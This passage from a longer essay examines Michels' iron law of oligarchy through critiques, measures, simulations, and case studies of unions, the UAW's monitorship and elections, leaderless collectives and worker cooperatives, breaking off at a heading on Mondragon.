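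Dankwart Rustow objected in 1966 to Michels' last step, from socialist parties to all parties. He called Michels' thesis "a brilliantly fallacious argument a fortiori", meaning an argument that what holds in the least likely case must hold everywhere else. But socialist parties were the least likely case only in their beliefs, so their example does not establish a universal law. Robert Dahl made the related argument that even if every party is an oligarchy, a country in which such parties compete need not be one. Similarly, shoppers have no say in how either of two supermarkets is run, but they are better off with two than with one.

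### Leach's model and an allotment society

The sociologist Darcy Leach summed up Michels' argument as "Bureaucracy happens. If bureaucracy happens, power rises. Power corrupts." In *The Iron Law of What Again?* (2005), Leach objected to two common ways of detecting oligarchy. Some researchers look only at the formal structure. A democratic structure is necessary but not sufficient to prevent oligarchy, and these researchers miss cliques that hold no office, a particular danger in groups that claim to have no leaders. Others look for goal displacement and growing caution, so they miss radical groups that a few people dominate.

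Leach's model classifies power as formal if it comes with an office and informal if it does not. Either kind can be legitimate or illegitimate. In this model, oligarchy is a concentration of illegitimate power, formal or informal, in the hands of an entrenched minority.

In a hypothetical allotment society, 600 members rent plots and elect a committee of nine every spring. The committee exercises formal, legitimate power when it sets the rents at an open meeting, as the rules require. An old gardener who holds no office has informal power that is just as legitimate. In practice he decides where the drains go, because everybody has noticed that he is usually right.

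Now suppose that just before the election the secretary, who keeps the membership list, strikes off eleven critics for late payment, although he lets his friends pay late. This is an illegitimate use of a formal power. Three former chairs hold no office, but they still have the password to the mailing list, and every year they settle the agenda with the secretary in a pub a week before the meeting. A petition with 380 signatures to halve the largest plots and let in people from the waiting list has not reached a vote in six years.

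By Leach's definition this is an oligarchy, though nobody could tell from the rule book. Elections take place on time, and new people join the committee. The clique need not be conservative, since the former chairs may want to turn the whole site over to a radical form of organic farming. Between them, the four hold every power over information. The secretary collects and sees the records, the former chairs can write to all the members, and the agenda meeting in the pub decides which questions anyone can vote on.

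If they put the petition to a fair vote and the members chose to keep the large plots, the same four people would look much more like respected veterans. The model therefore depends heavily on what "legitimate" means. An obvious test is whether members accept a use of power once they know about it, though members who get all their news from the former chairs might accept almost anything.

### Measures, and what they miss

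A researcher who cannot sit in the pub needs signs that are easier to count. It also helps to look for a direction instead of a verdict. Schumacher and Giger (2016) describe the law as a claim that parties inevitably become more formal and bureaucratic, and that this strengthens leaders against members. One can test such a claim by following the same organisations over time, without deciding exactly where oligarchy begins. Several measures are available:

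- Turnover is the share of office-holders who leave in a given period. If three of the nine committee seats change hands every spring, the average stay is about three years, which sounds healthy. But the allotment society's former chairs left office long ago, and turnover misses them entirely.
- Contested and close elections show whether members have a choice. Researchers can count the posts with at least two candidates and record the winner's margin. A single candidate may be a sign of fear or of contentment, or may just mean that nobody else wants to do the accounts. Two friends of the secretary can also produce a very close race.
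- The pay gap is the leader's pay divided by a typical member's. A leader who earns four times as much has a lot to lose by leaving office. The measure misses unpaid leaders, and a large gap may be one that the members voted for.
- The gap between leaders' and members' views comes from asking both groups the same questions. If 63% of the gardeners and 20% of the committee want smaller plots, the gap is 43 percentage points. This does not reveal whose view prevails. The gap can also be small because the leaders write the newsletter from which the members get their opinions.

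Counting ballots has similar limits, because a leader who chooses the date, the options and the wording can hold many votes without giving up much power. European parties now let their members vote on policies and candidates more often than they used to. Scarrow, Webb and Poguntke (2022), in *Intra-party decision-making in contemporary Europe*, ask whether this improves representation or leaves leaders "ruling with empty shells".

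The best-known large survey study of the gap between leaders and members is *How Iron Is the Iron Law of Oligarchy* (Rohrschneider, 1994), which used a survey of congress delegates from 52 parties in eleven West European countries. Rohrschneider examined whom the delegates would represent if their local branch and the national leadership disagreed. This is an indirect test, because it does not measure how far the delegates' opinions were from the members'. Delegates who supported the "New Politics", a label for newer causes such as environmental protection, leaned towards the branch, especially in socialist parties.

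This evidence counts against Michels' psychological argument, since he expected people to look to their leaders for guidance, and it comes from the same family of parties he studied. However, it is easier to favour the branch in a questionnaire than in a congress hall with the party leader watching. Supporters of new causes may also have backed the branches because their opponents still ran the party, and they might have backed the leaders if their own side had been in charge.

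### Two simulations

Researchers survey organisations long after their leaders have emerged. Cedric Perret and colleagues at Edinburgh Napier University have used computer simulations to study how leaders might emerge and what they might do next.

In *From disorganised equality to efficient hierarchy*, Perret, Hart and Powers (2020) simulated how size affects groups of up to 1,000 people who have to agree on something, such as the plan of an irrigation system. At each step one person speaks to thirty others, who shift their opinions towards the speaker's, until everyone's opinions are close together. Without a leader, larger groups took much longer to agree. With one leader they agreed sooner, and each extra member added less delay. In a further simulation, groups that agreed faster had more resources left over, and this advantage could be enough for hierarchy to spread even though leaders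 took a larger share. The leaders in these simulations know no more than anybody else, so size favours hierarchy even without the expert knowledge that Michels considered essential.

Much of this follows from how the model defines influence. When a leader speaks, each follower who is listening moves halfway towards the leader's opinion, but when a follower speaks to another follower, the listener moves only a hundredth of the way. With so little influence on each other, followers predictably need a leader. They also cannot vote, because the model describes societies without such institutions, whereas a union branch of 1,000 can end a discussion in five minutes with a show of hands.

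The earlier simulation, in *Can justice be fair when it is blind?* (Perret, Powers and colleagues, 2018), starts with the leader already in place. Every group has 500 people, made up of one leader, a clique of 24 and 475 followers, so the results can't show the effect of group size. In each round the group produces 1,000 units of resources, and the leader decides how unequally to divide them. An equal division would give everyone 2 units. By the model's formula, the most unequal division gives the leader about 13.5 units, each member of the clique about 5 and each follower about 1.8.

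People then judge the leader by averaging their own experience with that of the people they hear from. If more than a tenth of the group is too dissatisfied, the leader and the clique lose their places. For example, a follower might have a dissatisfaction of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 and rebel if her average rises above 0.25. If she hears only from four fully contented members of the clique, her average is 0.12 and she stays quiet. If she also hears from sixteen followers who are as unhappy as she is, it rises to 0.49 and she rebels.

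Leaders could therefore impose more inequality without provoking a revolt when followers were isolated. On a scale where 1 is the most unequal division, the highest level they could reach was 0.71 when the clique was best connected and the followers worst connected, and 0.35 in the opposite case. When the followers' tolerance could also change over time, links between followers still reduced inequality, but by less.

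This is the most useful result in the two studies because it quantifies the power to address the members. But the model assumes greed, since the leader has complete control over the division and a greedier leader always does better until there is a revolt. It can therefore show how poor communication protects an exploitative leader, but not that leaders become exploitative.

Other models also connect size with hierarchy, but for different reasons. In *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies*, larger groups become more hierarchical because they contain more conflict, even when no one needs to coordinate. Historical evidence that large societies became hierarchical would therefore not show which explanation is right. The usual starting point, that foraging societies were generally egalitarian, is also in doubt. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social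 influence* mentions archaeological signs of slavery on the Pacific Northwest coast as one reason to question it.

### Democracy as a continuing contest

Drochon accepts that a few people will always lead, and asks what democracy can still mean. His answer draws on an image near the end of Michels' book, which compares democratic movements to waves that keep breaking on the same shoal. New accusers denounce the old leaders as traitors, win power, merge with the old ruling class and then face accusers of their own. Michels called this cycle a "cruel game", but Drochon calls it "dynamic democracy" and locates democracy in the repeated challenge instead of in any fixed set of institutions.

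Hugo Drochon developed the idea in a 2026 book, *Elites and Democracy*. In *There Are Always Elites*, an interview with Levitin, he says that a movement from below needs part of the established elite to join it, and may fail even then. In Democracy Paradox's *Hugo Drochon Says Elites Are Inevitable* (2026), he borrows the French theorist Raymond Aron's distinction between divided and united elites. People can turn to one group of leaders for help against another only if the elites are divided. The German socialists' split in 1917 fits this rather well. Members who opposed the war got their own party partly because a group of deputies had already broken with the leadership.

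Some critics have told Drochon that his theory is about competing elites, not democracy, and a reviewer in American Affairs reads the book as a case for a proper kind of elite rule. Drochon replies that new forms of participation would only produce new elites, who might be better or worse. But on this view, whoever leads a successful revolt counts as an elite, so nothing could refute the claim that elites always rule. His suggestion that oligarchy and democracy are two ends of a scale is more helpful, because it lets us ask whether a revolt left ordinary members with more say than before. Drochon accepts that sometimes it will not.

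### Andreessen's version

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-created the Mosaic web browser, draws a very different lesson. He found Michels through James Burnham's *The Machiavellians*. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Marc Andreessen*, he sums up the law as "democracy is fake". He misremembers the German party as a communist car workers' union, which is harmless, but he also changes the argument. According to Andreessen, a minority always rules because the masses cannot organise. Michels thought that the masses could organise and had to, and that their leaders' power grew out of that organisation.

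Soon after the 2024 US election, Marc Andreessen said in The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* that America was an oligarchy, like every other society in history. He said the ruling elite might or might not have the people's interests at heart, but it was a myth that the people voted it in and out. He answered "Both" when Bari Weiss asked whether he was a turncoat or had left a corrupt old elite for a new one.

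*Marc Andreessen's Manifesto for Rule by the Few*, Christopher Marquis's 2025 reply in Jacobin, accuses Andreessen of distorting Michels to justify putting Silicon Valley's "builders" in charge and making public institutions follow them. Marquis reads Michels as warning against leaders who claim a monopoly on insight and dismiss the public as too ignorant to take part. This reading is generous, since Michels himself had a low opinion of the masses. But Marquis is right that Andreessen's conclusion does not follow, because even if somebody will always lead, we still have to decide who it should be and who should be able to stop them.

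Andreessen's own remarks also count against the word "fake". Earlier in the Fridman interview, he argued that money does not decide American elections because "the voters actually have a voice and they actually exercise it". Later he praised the founders for making the House of Representatives face election every two years so that it would respond to the will of the people. Frequent elections can have that effect only if voters can remove the people who govern them.

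## Unions as the test, from the printers of 1956 to the car workers

American unions are a good place to see whether members remove their leaders, because federal law requires unions to hold fair elections and anyone can count the results. Members mostly keep their leaders. *Union Democracy Reexamined* (Levi, Olson and colleagues, 2008) cites Edelstein and Warner's (1976) comparison of American and British unions, which found that sitting officers rarely lost.

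### The printers' two parties

The International Typographical Union, which organised printers in the United States and Canada, was the famous exception to Michels' law. Seymour Martin Lipset noticed this in the 1940s, and his teacher, the sociologist Robert Merton, encouraged him to write about it. Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman published the result as *Union Democracy* (1956). They agreed with Michels that all organisations tend towards oligarchy, and they chose the printers because studying a union that had escaped it might reveal what usually goes wrong elsewhere.

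They studied the union's history and voting records, and interviewed more than 400 members in New York. This let them compare what a printer thought with how the men around him voted.

Two standing parties, the Progressives and the Independents, competed for the union's offices, and the top posts changed hands fairly often. Each party was willing to expose the other's misconduct. Local unions had founded the national one and kept much of their autonomy, so a politician who lost a national election could still build support locally. Members elected their national officers directly. They could also force a referendum, which Tolbert and Hiatt see as a check on the leaders' control of the agenda.

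Officials earned little more than working printers, so a defeated president could go back to his trade without the financial disaster that Michels thought made leaders cling to office. Printers also worked odd hours, which led them to spend their free time together. They met at union headquarters and argued about union politics in the "chapel", their name for the union's organisation in a single shop.

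The leaders still collected the union's records, but their other three powers over information were weak. They could not easily keep the records to themselves, because the opposition presumably included former officers who knew what the files contained. They had a newspaper, but members also heard from the rival party, the locals and talk in the chapels. Michels had rejected referendums largely because leaders would write the questions, but among the printers members could write them too. A standing opposition also makes leaders less indispensable, because there is always a second group of people who have done the job or prepared to do it.

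The printers' union refutes the strict English version of Michels' law but not the claim that organisations tend towards oligarchy, and Edelstein and Warner found very few unions like it. It is also poor evidence about what makes a union democratic. The printers had parties, referendums, modest official pay, autonomous locals, a skilled trade and odd hours all at once, and Tolbert and Hiatt point out that nobody can separate the effects.

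Kay Stratton went back to the union about thirty years later and found that it too had drifted towards oligarchy. By then computers were replacing typesetters, and in 1987 the union merged into the Communications Workers of America. According to Levi and colleagues, Stratton concluded that Michels' tendencies eventually prevail. Another reading is possible, because Michels derived oligarchy from growth, while the printers' trade was shrinking, which must have left fewer of the shops and friendships that had kept the union's politics going. And if the law sets no limit on how long oligarchy can take to develop, no union's history could refute it.

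### What the March of Dimes did after polio

The classic case of goal displacement is the March of Dimes, a charity that began in the 1930s and mobilised thousands of volunteers to raise money against polio. David Sills studied them in *The Volunteers* (1957), soon after a vaccine had removed most of the reason for their work. By then, Tolbert and Hiatt write, the charity had full-time staff, long-term contracts for its facilities and considerable skill in managing volunteers. Instead of closing, it took up birth defects in 1958, a problem unlikely ever to be eliminated.

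Tolbert and Hiatt suspect that changes like this mostly serve leaders who want to keep the organisation going. They add that the researchers who described such changes seldom said so openly and paid much less attention than Michels did to whether the leaders exploited anyone.

The March of Dimes is good evidence that an organisation can survive the loss of its purpose, but very little evidence of exploitation. The vaccine had largely dealt with polio, so the staff did not abandon that cause to save their jobs. A volunteer who disliked the new cause could stop collecting dimes immediately, whereas a union member may have to change jobs to get away from his leaders. To call this oligarchy, one would have to show that the volunteers wanted to close the charity, or do something else with it, and that the staff overruled them.

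### Renewal from above

By the 1990s many American unions were doing little of the work they still had to do. Their officials negotiated contracts and handled members' complaints, a routine known as "servicing", while membership fell. In *Breaking the Iron Law of Oligarchy* (2000), Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman asked how some of these unions had managed to change.

*What it Takes for Unions to Enlarge Their Mission* (Voss, 2013) describes how Voss and Sherman compared fourteen locals in northern California. The locals belonged to three national unions, for service employees, hotel and restaurant workers, and food and commercial workers. Voss and Sherman interviewed 29 organisers and officials. They looked at how many staff recruited new workers, how many serviced existing contracts, and whether the local taught members to settle their own grievances. They also checked for newer tactics, such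 as alliances with community groups and public campaigns against companies.

About a third of the locals had clearly changed. In the others, members clung to the services they knew and hesitated over civil disobedience, while staff feared for their power or their jobs. Voss found three conditions that together explained the difference:

- A crisis had brought in new leaders, through a local election or through intervention by the national union.
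- Experienced activists had joined the staff. In every transformed local, at least half the staff came from outside the membership, and almost all of these had worked in other social movements.
- The national union had supported the change with money and trained organisers.

Some national unions went further and put locals under trusteeship, taking them over and installing leaders of their own choosing. This makes the title of the 2000 paper misleading. Voss and Sherman measured whether a local had stopped being cautious, which bears on goal displacement, but not whether members could overrule or remove their leaders. If most members of a local wanted good servicing and the national office appointed someone who gave them street protests, a minority's wishes prevailed over the majority's. Such a local had become more radical and, at least for a while, more oligarchic.

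One defence of the trusteeships is that some of the old officers may have been so secure that members could not have removed them, and a trustee who later holds a fair election has arguably given the members back some control. But Voss and Sherman interviewed organisers and officials, so their evidence doesn't show how the members saw the trusteeships. All three national unions were also promoting new kinds of organising in the region at the time, so these fourteen locals provide little evidence of what a local could do by itself if its national leaders opposed change.

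Levi and colleagues make a similar objection. They accept that hiring militant organisers from outside may cure bureaucratic caution, but doubt that it gives members more power inside their union. They cite the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, which represents dockworkers on the American West Coast, as a union that managed both.

### Overruling Harry Bridges

The longshore union had no standing parties, and Harry Bridges was its president for forty years, starting in 1937. He stood for election nineteen times and faced an opponent only in 1941 and 1949. By the usual measures of turnover and contested elections, the union looks like a clear case of oligarchy.

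Levi and colleagues looked at decisions made between elections and found that Bridges kept losing. In 1950 he wanted the union to stay in the World Federation of Trade Unions, a left-wing international body, and he had been arguing for this in the union newspaper since 1947. Members and local officers sent in protests, the San Francisco local demanded that he give way or resign, and the union's delegates voted 63 to 9 to leave. In 1971 the dockworkers rejected the employers' plan and struck against his advice. They stayed out for 134 days and did not get what they wanted.

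The 1950 vote suggests that the power to address the members has limits, since Bridges had three years to persuade them through his column and failed. The dockworkers could also talk to each other at the hiring hall, which they had won control of after a strike in 1934. They gathered there every day to be sent out to ships, so a man who disagreed with the newspaper could tell a roomful of colleagues before work.

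The rules also helped. Members voted by secret ballot on contracts and strikes, and 15% of them could force a vote on recalling an officer. Officers' pay stayed in line with the members', and officers who lost elections usually went back to the docks, as the union's president Brian McWilliams did in 2000. Turnout among the longshore workers was typically around 45%. It rose when the government or other unions threatened them, or when the presidency was really contested, and reached 78.5% in 1977, when they chose Bridges' successor. Members in other trades, such as hotels and pineapple canning, voted less, and their turnout fell to about 20% in the later contested elections.

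Two facts make the union look less democratic. Casual dockworkers had no vote at all, and those on the intermediate "B-list" could vote on contracts but not for officers. And the members created the union in 1937 by voting in a referendum to join a new federation, the Congress of Industrial Organizations, but many did not realise that this also meant leaving the old one, much as Michels would have predicted.

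Levi and colleagues are also rather fond of their subject, and they had funding from the Harry Bridges Center for Labor Studies. They chose fifteen issues over which the leaders had clashed with the members or with one another, so the sample can show that leaders sometimes lost on things they cared about, but not how often. Still, the members kept Bridges in office for decades while continuing to refuse him some of what he wanted.

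### The car workers get a vote

Unlike the longshore workers, who made their own rules, members of the United Auto Workers (UAW) got theirs after a criminal investigation. Until then, members elected convention delegates, who elected the top officers, and a single caucus had won for about seventy years.

Prosecutors convicted twelve UAW leaders, including two former presidents, Dennis Williams and Gary Jones. Labor Notes' *On Eve of Election, UAW's Shawn Fain Stands Up to Government Monitor* (2026) reports that Fiat Chrysler paid off one official's mortgage and that prosecutors charged another with taking $1.99 million in kickbacks from suppliers of union merchandise. Company executives said they aimed to keep the union's negotiators "fat, dumb, and happy". Cassinelli had complained that Michels gave too little evidence of secure leaders harming their members, and these convictions provide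 some.

The union settled with the Justice Department in January 2021. Under the agreement, which a federal court enforces, the lawyer Neil Barofsky became the union's monitor for six years, and the members voted on whether to elect the top officers directly. Again a crisis and an outside power started the reform, but this time the outsiders let the members vote instead of choosing a leader for them, as the California trusteeships had done.

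In *Monitor's Referendum Report*, Barofsky describes who controlled the information in that vote. He was responsible for the ballot's wording, which he worked out with the union, two government departments and the members' groups. Any member could register as an advocate and email the union's whole mailing list through a contractor, who never released the list. Forty-nine members or groups registered. One of them, the reform group Unite All Workers for Democracy, also paid for a postal mailing to 76,511 members. Barofsky held an online debate in which 28 people spoke, but nobody from the union's executive board took part, and the union declined to post the recording on its website.

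Of 140,586 voters, 89,615 (63.7%) chose direct elections. The old officers had lost their usual control over the wording and the mailing list before the vote, but one case is not enough to prove that this caused their defeat, particularly so soon after two former presidents had pleaded guilty.

Few members used their new right in the first direct election, held in late 2022. The contractor counted 104,766 votes from more than a million eligible members and retirees, a turnout of about 9%, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2023), which is hostile to the union's officials. Will Lehman, a losing candidate, alleged systematic voter suppression. Barofsky rejected his protest and denied that turnout was low, which is hard to accept given that turnout among the longshore workers was 45%.

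The incumbents also kept some of their old advantages. Barofsky (2023), in *Supplement to Monitor's Seventh Status Report*, records that their slate used union resources to send a campaign email, after which he offered all the candidates a remedy. Two locals also campaigned for the slate on their official Facebook pages until he had the posts taken down. The challenger, Shawn Fain, still beat the sitting president, Ray Curry, in a run-off in March 2023, but by fewer than 500 votes, so anything that reached a few hundred more members could have changed the result.

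Officials can also cut dissidents off from other members in more ordinary ways. In *Stamping Out the Sparks*, Wright (2023) calls this "containment" and studies it partly in a UAW local of student workers at the University of California. Reformers ran experiments there from 2011, but Wright finds that the local had become bureaucratic again by 2017–19. Wright nevertheless rejects an automatic iron law and sees union bureaucracy as the outcome of a struggle that the rank and file have mostly lost.

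### The fight over the files

Barofsky also had to investigate misconduct, and he needed the union's documents to do it. He was soon in dispute with the old leadership. According to National Review's *UAW President Shawn Fain Is under Investigation for Financial Misconduct* (2024), he reported in July 2022 that cooperation had worsened sharply the previous winter, and that the union and its lawyers had tried to hide an internal investigation from him.

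Fain's slate had promised "No Corruption", but the dispute went on. In early 2024 Barofsky began to investigate a quarrel between Fain and the secretary-treasurer, Margaret Mock, who had won office on the same slate. He asked for some 116,000 documents. By June he had received about 2,600, or roughly 2%, according to a passage from his report quoted on the World Socialist Web Site (2024). ABC News' *Federal watchdog investigates UAW president Shawn Fain, accuses union of being uncooperative* noted that most of those had arrived in the week before he published the report.

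The union replied that the settlement gave the monitor no right to legally privileged documents or to papers about bargaining strategy. The argument has some merit, because leaked strike plans weaken a union's bargaining position, and Michels himself thought that strikes require secrecy. But the union also insisted on deciding which papers were exempt, and it blacked out parts of several hundred documents. *Monitor's Eleventh Status Report* (Barofsky, 2025) describes the court's ruling against the union on 16 December 2024. The union had to hand over everything the monitor had asked for, except that it could hold back for review minutes or recordings of meetings about bargaining strategy or legal advice. The monitor could not pass privileged material to the government or the public without the union's consent.

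The union eventually produced about 128,000 documents, some as late as May 2025. Text and WhatsApp messages from about five people were still missing when Barofsky published his findings that June, in the UAW Monitor's *Monitor's Twelfth Status Report* (2025). The case centred on an internal report to the executive board in February 2024, which accused Mock of using the expense rules as a political weapon. She had refused to waive those rules for some of Fain's staff, in one case over a pizza bill. Barofsky rejected almost all the charges, finding only that she had wrongly picked her own designs for strike signs. He also found that the president's office had heavily influenced the report and had scripted the motion against her so that it would seem to come from someone else.

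Mock had no warning of the accusations. The board backed Fain with two votes against and one abstention, and he took eleven departments away from her and took over nine of them himself. The board members could not tell who had shaped the document in front of them. Michels wrote about leaders who kept records from ordinary members, but on Barofsky's account, Fain used the same power as president against other leaders.

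The conflict continued through the next year. In November 2025 Barofsky complained that the board had shut him out of meetings of a committee on the union's internal culture, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2025). A month later Fain's chief of staff resigned. According to the trade outlet CBT News, the union also agreed to restore Mock's departments and reinstated Rich Boyer, a vice president whom Fain had removed from the department that deals with Stellantis, Fiat Chrysler's successor.

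In April 2026 Barofsky reported that Fain had also falsely accused Mock of mishandling the union's investments (Bloomberg Government, *UAW Head Falsely Accused Official of Wrongdoing, Filing Says*, 2026). Barofsky did find failures of supervision over the investments, some of them in Mock's own office, according to the Miami Herald. In June he rejected all seven of Fain's reasons for removing Boyer.

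Fain called the June report false and told Michigan Public (2026) that Boyer had made concessions to Stellantis in bargaining and failed to enforce the contract. Fain's supporters think the monitor, Barofsky, has a grudge. According to Labor Notes, Barofsky phoned Fain in late 2023 to argue against the board's call for a ceasefire in Gaza, and later admitted that the subject was outside his job. A union democracy lawyer told the magazine that a monitor is "a prosecutor, not a judge", and that officers he charges are entitled to a trial before someone else. Barofsky's law firm has received $25.39 million from the union since 2021, CBT News reports.

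These are fair reasons not to treat his findings as verdicts. They do not explain why the union took a year and a court order to produce the documents, or why its previous leaders had also withheld information. Two rival leaderships handled the files in much the same way, which fits Michels' view that the office matters more than the person who holds it.

Members saw very little of this material. They could read Barofsky's public reports, but the documents went only to him. When Barofsky wrote in 2024 about an outside assessment of the union's culture, the business professor Marick Masters suggested releasing the assessment itself to members, according to ArcaMax's *UAW monitor report highlights 'culture of fear,' presidential oversight concerns*.

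### The second election

In October 2026 the members re-elected Fain with 68% of the vote against five opponents. Boyer came second with 14%. Labor Notes' *UAW President Shawn Fain Wins Reelection Victory* (2026) puts turnout at a little over 10%, so about 7% of those eligible voted for him. In the University of California local, 2,500 of 60,000 members voted.

Labor Notes, which is sympathetic to Fain, interviewed a dozen members, most of whom cared little about the quarrels at headquarters and voted on the basis of their pay. In 2023 Fain had led a strike against the three big Detroit carmakers, and the magazine values the resulting contracts at four times the gains of the previous four rounds combined. The strike fits poorly with Michels' expectation that leaders grow cautious as they become secure. The members' priorities also weaken the hope that voters in direct elections would punish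 a leader for how he treats the records.

The UAW is not clearly an oligarchy by the definition used here. Its members removed one president in 2023, and most of those who voted in 2026 wanted to keep his successor. But unlike the printers' union, it still lacks an organised opposition that stays close enough to power to know what is in the files. Mock lost her post. *Unofficial Results of the 2026 UAW International Officer Election* (Mayhugh, 2026) lists among the new officers the two regional directors who proposed and seconded the motion against her, one of whom is now a vice president. Fain's slate holds every seat on the board except one regional director's. Barofsky's six-year term ends in May 2027, and unless the court extends it, that director will be the only person outside the slate who is present when the board reads its reports.

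## Collectives and worker cooperatives since the 1970s

The printers and the longshore workers kept their leaders in check with ballots, recalls and rule books. But around 1970, many activists thought that offices and rules created leaders in the first place, so they founded groups with neither.

### Groups without officers

The discussion groups of the American women's liberation movement mostly had no officers and no agreed way of taking decisions. Freeman (1972), in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, argued that these groups had elites anyway. She published the essay in the magazine *The Second Wave* under the name "Joreen", and others reprinted and translated it around the world, usually without asking her.

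Jo Freeman wrote that elites are just "groups of friends who also happen to participate in the same political activities". Suppose twenty women meet every Tuesday and five of them also have dinner together at the weekend. By Tuesday the five have already discussed what is coming up, while the other fifteen arrive with separate opinions. In the meeting the five listen to one another more closely than to the rest, interrupt one another less and repeat one another's points.

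If the group has no newsletter or regular reports, these friendships are its only channel of communication. The friends then control who can address the members, and they have usually settled a question before anyone else hears about it. The group cannot take this power away because it never granted it. Freeman writes that in many cities the inner circle admitted only women married to New Left men, partly because those men had the mailing lists and printing presses. Women with full-time jobs could rarely join because they had no time for all the meetings and socialising.

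Michels attributed oligarchy mainly to size and expert knowledge, but Freeman's groups were small and had little expertise. Their trouble came from having too few rules, since a newcomer can challenge a procedure only if she knows about it. In Leach's terms, the friends' power was informal. Freeman thought a group was often healthiest when it had a formal structure and two circles of friends competing for office, which is roughly what the printers had.

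She proposed seven principles. A group should delegate specific tasks by a democratic procedure, hold people responsible for them and spread authority as widely as reasonable. It should choose people for ability and interest instead of popularity, rotate the tasks, share resources such as a darkroom, and pass information to everyone as often as possible. She warned that people who keep a task too long come to treat it as their property, while those who give it up too soon never learn to do it well.

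Freeman conceded that an unstructured group could work if it had one narrow task, similar members, constant communication and at least two people who could do each job. She put the limit at about five people, or up to fifteen in overlapping subgroups. The number of pairs rises from 10 in a group of five to 105 in a group of fifteen, so keeping everybody informed by conversation soon becomes impractical.

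Cathy Levine replied in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (Black Rose, 1974) that loose groups were a deliberate strategy, which Freeman had maligned. The disagreement is partly about what such groups are for, since Freeman herself thought them excellent for talking about one's life but bad at running a campaign. Freeman does not count how many groups had informal elites, so her essay is better evidence of how these elites form than of how common they are.

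### Sharing out the expertise

In 1979 the sociologist Joyce Rothschild-Whitt described five Californian organisations that had tried something like Freeman's middle way: a free clinic, a legal collective, a food cooperative, a free school and a newspaper. From her study of them she built a model of the "collectivist organisation", in which authority belongs to the whole group and members decide by consensus. Koskinen (1995), in *Karismaattinen, kollektivistinen ja kollegiaalinen organisaatio*, treats it as one of three later additions to Max Weber's types of organisation. None of the three rests on the authority of rules and offices.

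In this model, members rotate jobs, work in teams and teach one another what they know, so that nobody becomes indispensable as the only person who understands the accounts. The Italian farm workers' leagues had done something similar with their open books.

Rotating jobs more often spreads skills faster but leaves more of the work to beginners. Suppose a collective has twelve members and its bookkeeping takes three months to learn. If the job changes hands every six months, everyone has done it within six years, but a beginner keeps the books half the time. If it changes every two years, a beginner keeps them only an eighth of the time, but it takes twenty-four years for everyone to have a turn. Apprenticeship, which Freeman also recommended, eases this trade-off by having two people spend time on one job.

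Consensus also takes a lot of time. A weekly three-hour meeting of twenty people uses sixty working hours, or one and a half full-time jobs. It requires members to know one another, which keeps the organisation small, and to agree about most things already. Rothschild-Whitt found that collectives therefore tended to recruit friends and people with similar values. This avoids much argument, but it shuts out people from other backgrounds and builds the kind of friendship network Freeman described into the staff.

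### A café without a chef

In *High Performance and Workplace Democracy. Can They Be Combined?*, Varkarolis, King and Mutch (2019) follow about ten years of attempted job rotation at Pagkaki, a café in Athens that its workers have owned and run together since 2010, on equal pay. The workers designed the menu so that nobody would have to be a chef. Everyone was supposed to cook, wait at tables, make coffee, play the music and clean.

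Some members still became specialists. One complained within the first year that only he could handle a screwdriver. Another, Orestis Varkarolis, had a business education and looked after the finances. At first this worked well. When two members vetoed each other over which premises to rent, the group calculated the likely results together, and both withdrew their vetoes. Members set prices in the weekly meeting with a spreadsheet, where they could change a figure and immediately see the effect.

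In 2014, during a quarrel over expelling a member, some people objected that Varkarolis's expertise had created an informal hierarchy. The group split. The remaining members tried harder to rotate jobs. Varkarolis showed ten people how to calculate the prices, but none of them took over the job. One member told a meeting that they hated finance, maths and computers. Varkarolis grew frustrated and withdrew from some of the work, partly to make room for the others, and a few months later the café unexpectedly had to cut wages. By September 2018 nobody had an overall picture of its finances.

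The treasurer was indispensable in the way Michels described, but he did not become an oligarch, because his colleagues accused him in open meetings and refused the system he wanted. As a result, they had lower wages and bad bookkeeping. So a group can depend heavily on someone without obeying him, at least when it is small enough for everybody to argue with him every week.

The café's next plan was to let Varkarolis run the finances for a time, with open books and training for the others. The model comes from the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who wanted specialists to work out the consequences of each option and leave the choice to everyone else. All members can see the records, but the specialist still collects them and decides which options to work out, and so largely shapes how the question is worded. The old spreadsheet was better in this respect, because anyone in the room could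 add an option.

Varkarolis is also the study's first author, and he concludes that the group should have made better use of people like him. The members who left in 2014 might give a different account. Still, the failed handovers are hard to dismiss. The café kept rotating some other jobs, such as chairing meetings and taking minutes, despite complaints about the results.

### The degeneration thesis

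A worker cooperative is a firm that its workers own and control, usually with one vote each. According to the degeneration thesis, cooperatives survive only by turning into ordinary firms. The thesis goes back to Beatrice and Sidney Webb's research in the 1890s. The French sociologist Albert Meister formulated it as a four-stage life cycle that ends with managers in control.

The thesis combines two processes. In the one Michels described, members lose control to specialists. In the other, which can happen without any managers, members who leave are replaced by employees who have no vote. For example, twenty members who share a yearly surplus of 200,000 euros get 10,000 each. If ten retire, the other ten replace them with employees on a fixed wage, and the surplus stays the same, each remaining member gets 20,000. The ten may still run their own affairs as complete equals, but half the workforce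 no longer has a vote.

Cooperatives can resist this temptation. COMEBO Industries, a French cooperative that builds machinery and steel frames, has come close to bankruptcy, but 78 of its 82 regular workers are full members. The other four are recent hires or apprentices.

The evidence on managers is mixed. Wuisman and Mannan argue in *Mitigating the Democratic Entropy of Worker Cooperatives* that as cooperatives grow, managers become entrenched and members lose interest. Small and medium-sized cooperatives keep their general assemblies and elect directors, but members no longer participate effectively. Varkarolis and colleagues, however, cite several studies in which democracy declined and then recovered. Chris Cornforth and colleagues found no life cycle that all cooperatives followed, and concluded that members had real choices. Hunt found decline and recovery in Canadian cooperatives,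 as did Eric Batstone in a sample of sixty French ones.

Cooperatives can plausibly recover from oligarchy because members who have stopped voting keep the right to vote. They can replace the board at the next assembly without buying anyone out, which employees of an ordinary company cannot do. However, samples of existing cooperatives leave out those that failed or were sold to investors, so they probably make recovery look more common than it is.

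The failure of a cooperative does not always support Michels' thesis either. In the United States, Gamson and Levin (1984) identified a lack of skilled members, or reluctance to attract them, as a key obstacle to survival, which means that those cooperatives had too little specialisation. The sociologist Kristin Plys found that experiments with self-management in the Third World from the 1950s to the 1970s failed less for economic reasons than because they threatened governments. Quijoux's *The power of the union* cites her article as part of a literature that regularly looks for the causes of collapse. When a government destroys a cooperative, we cannot learn from its failure whether its managers would have taken over.

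### Mondragon

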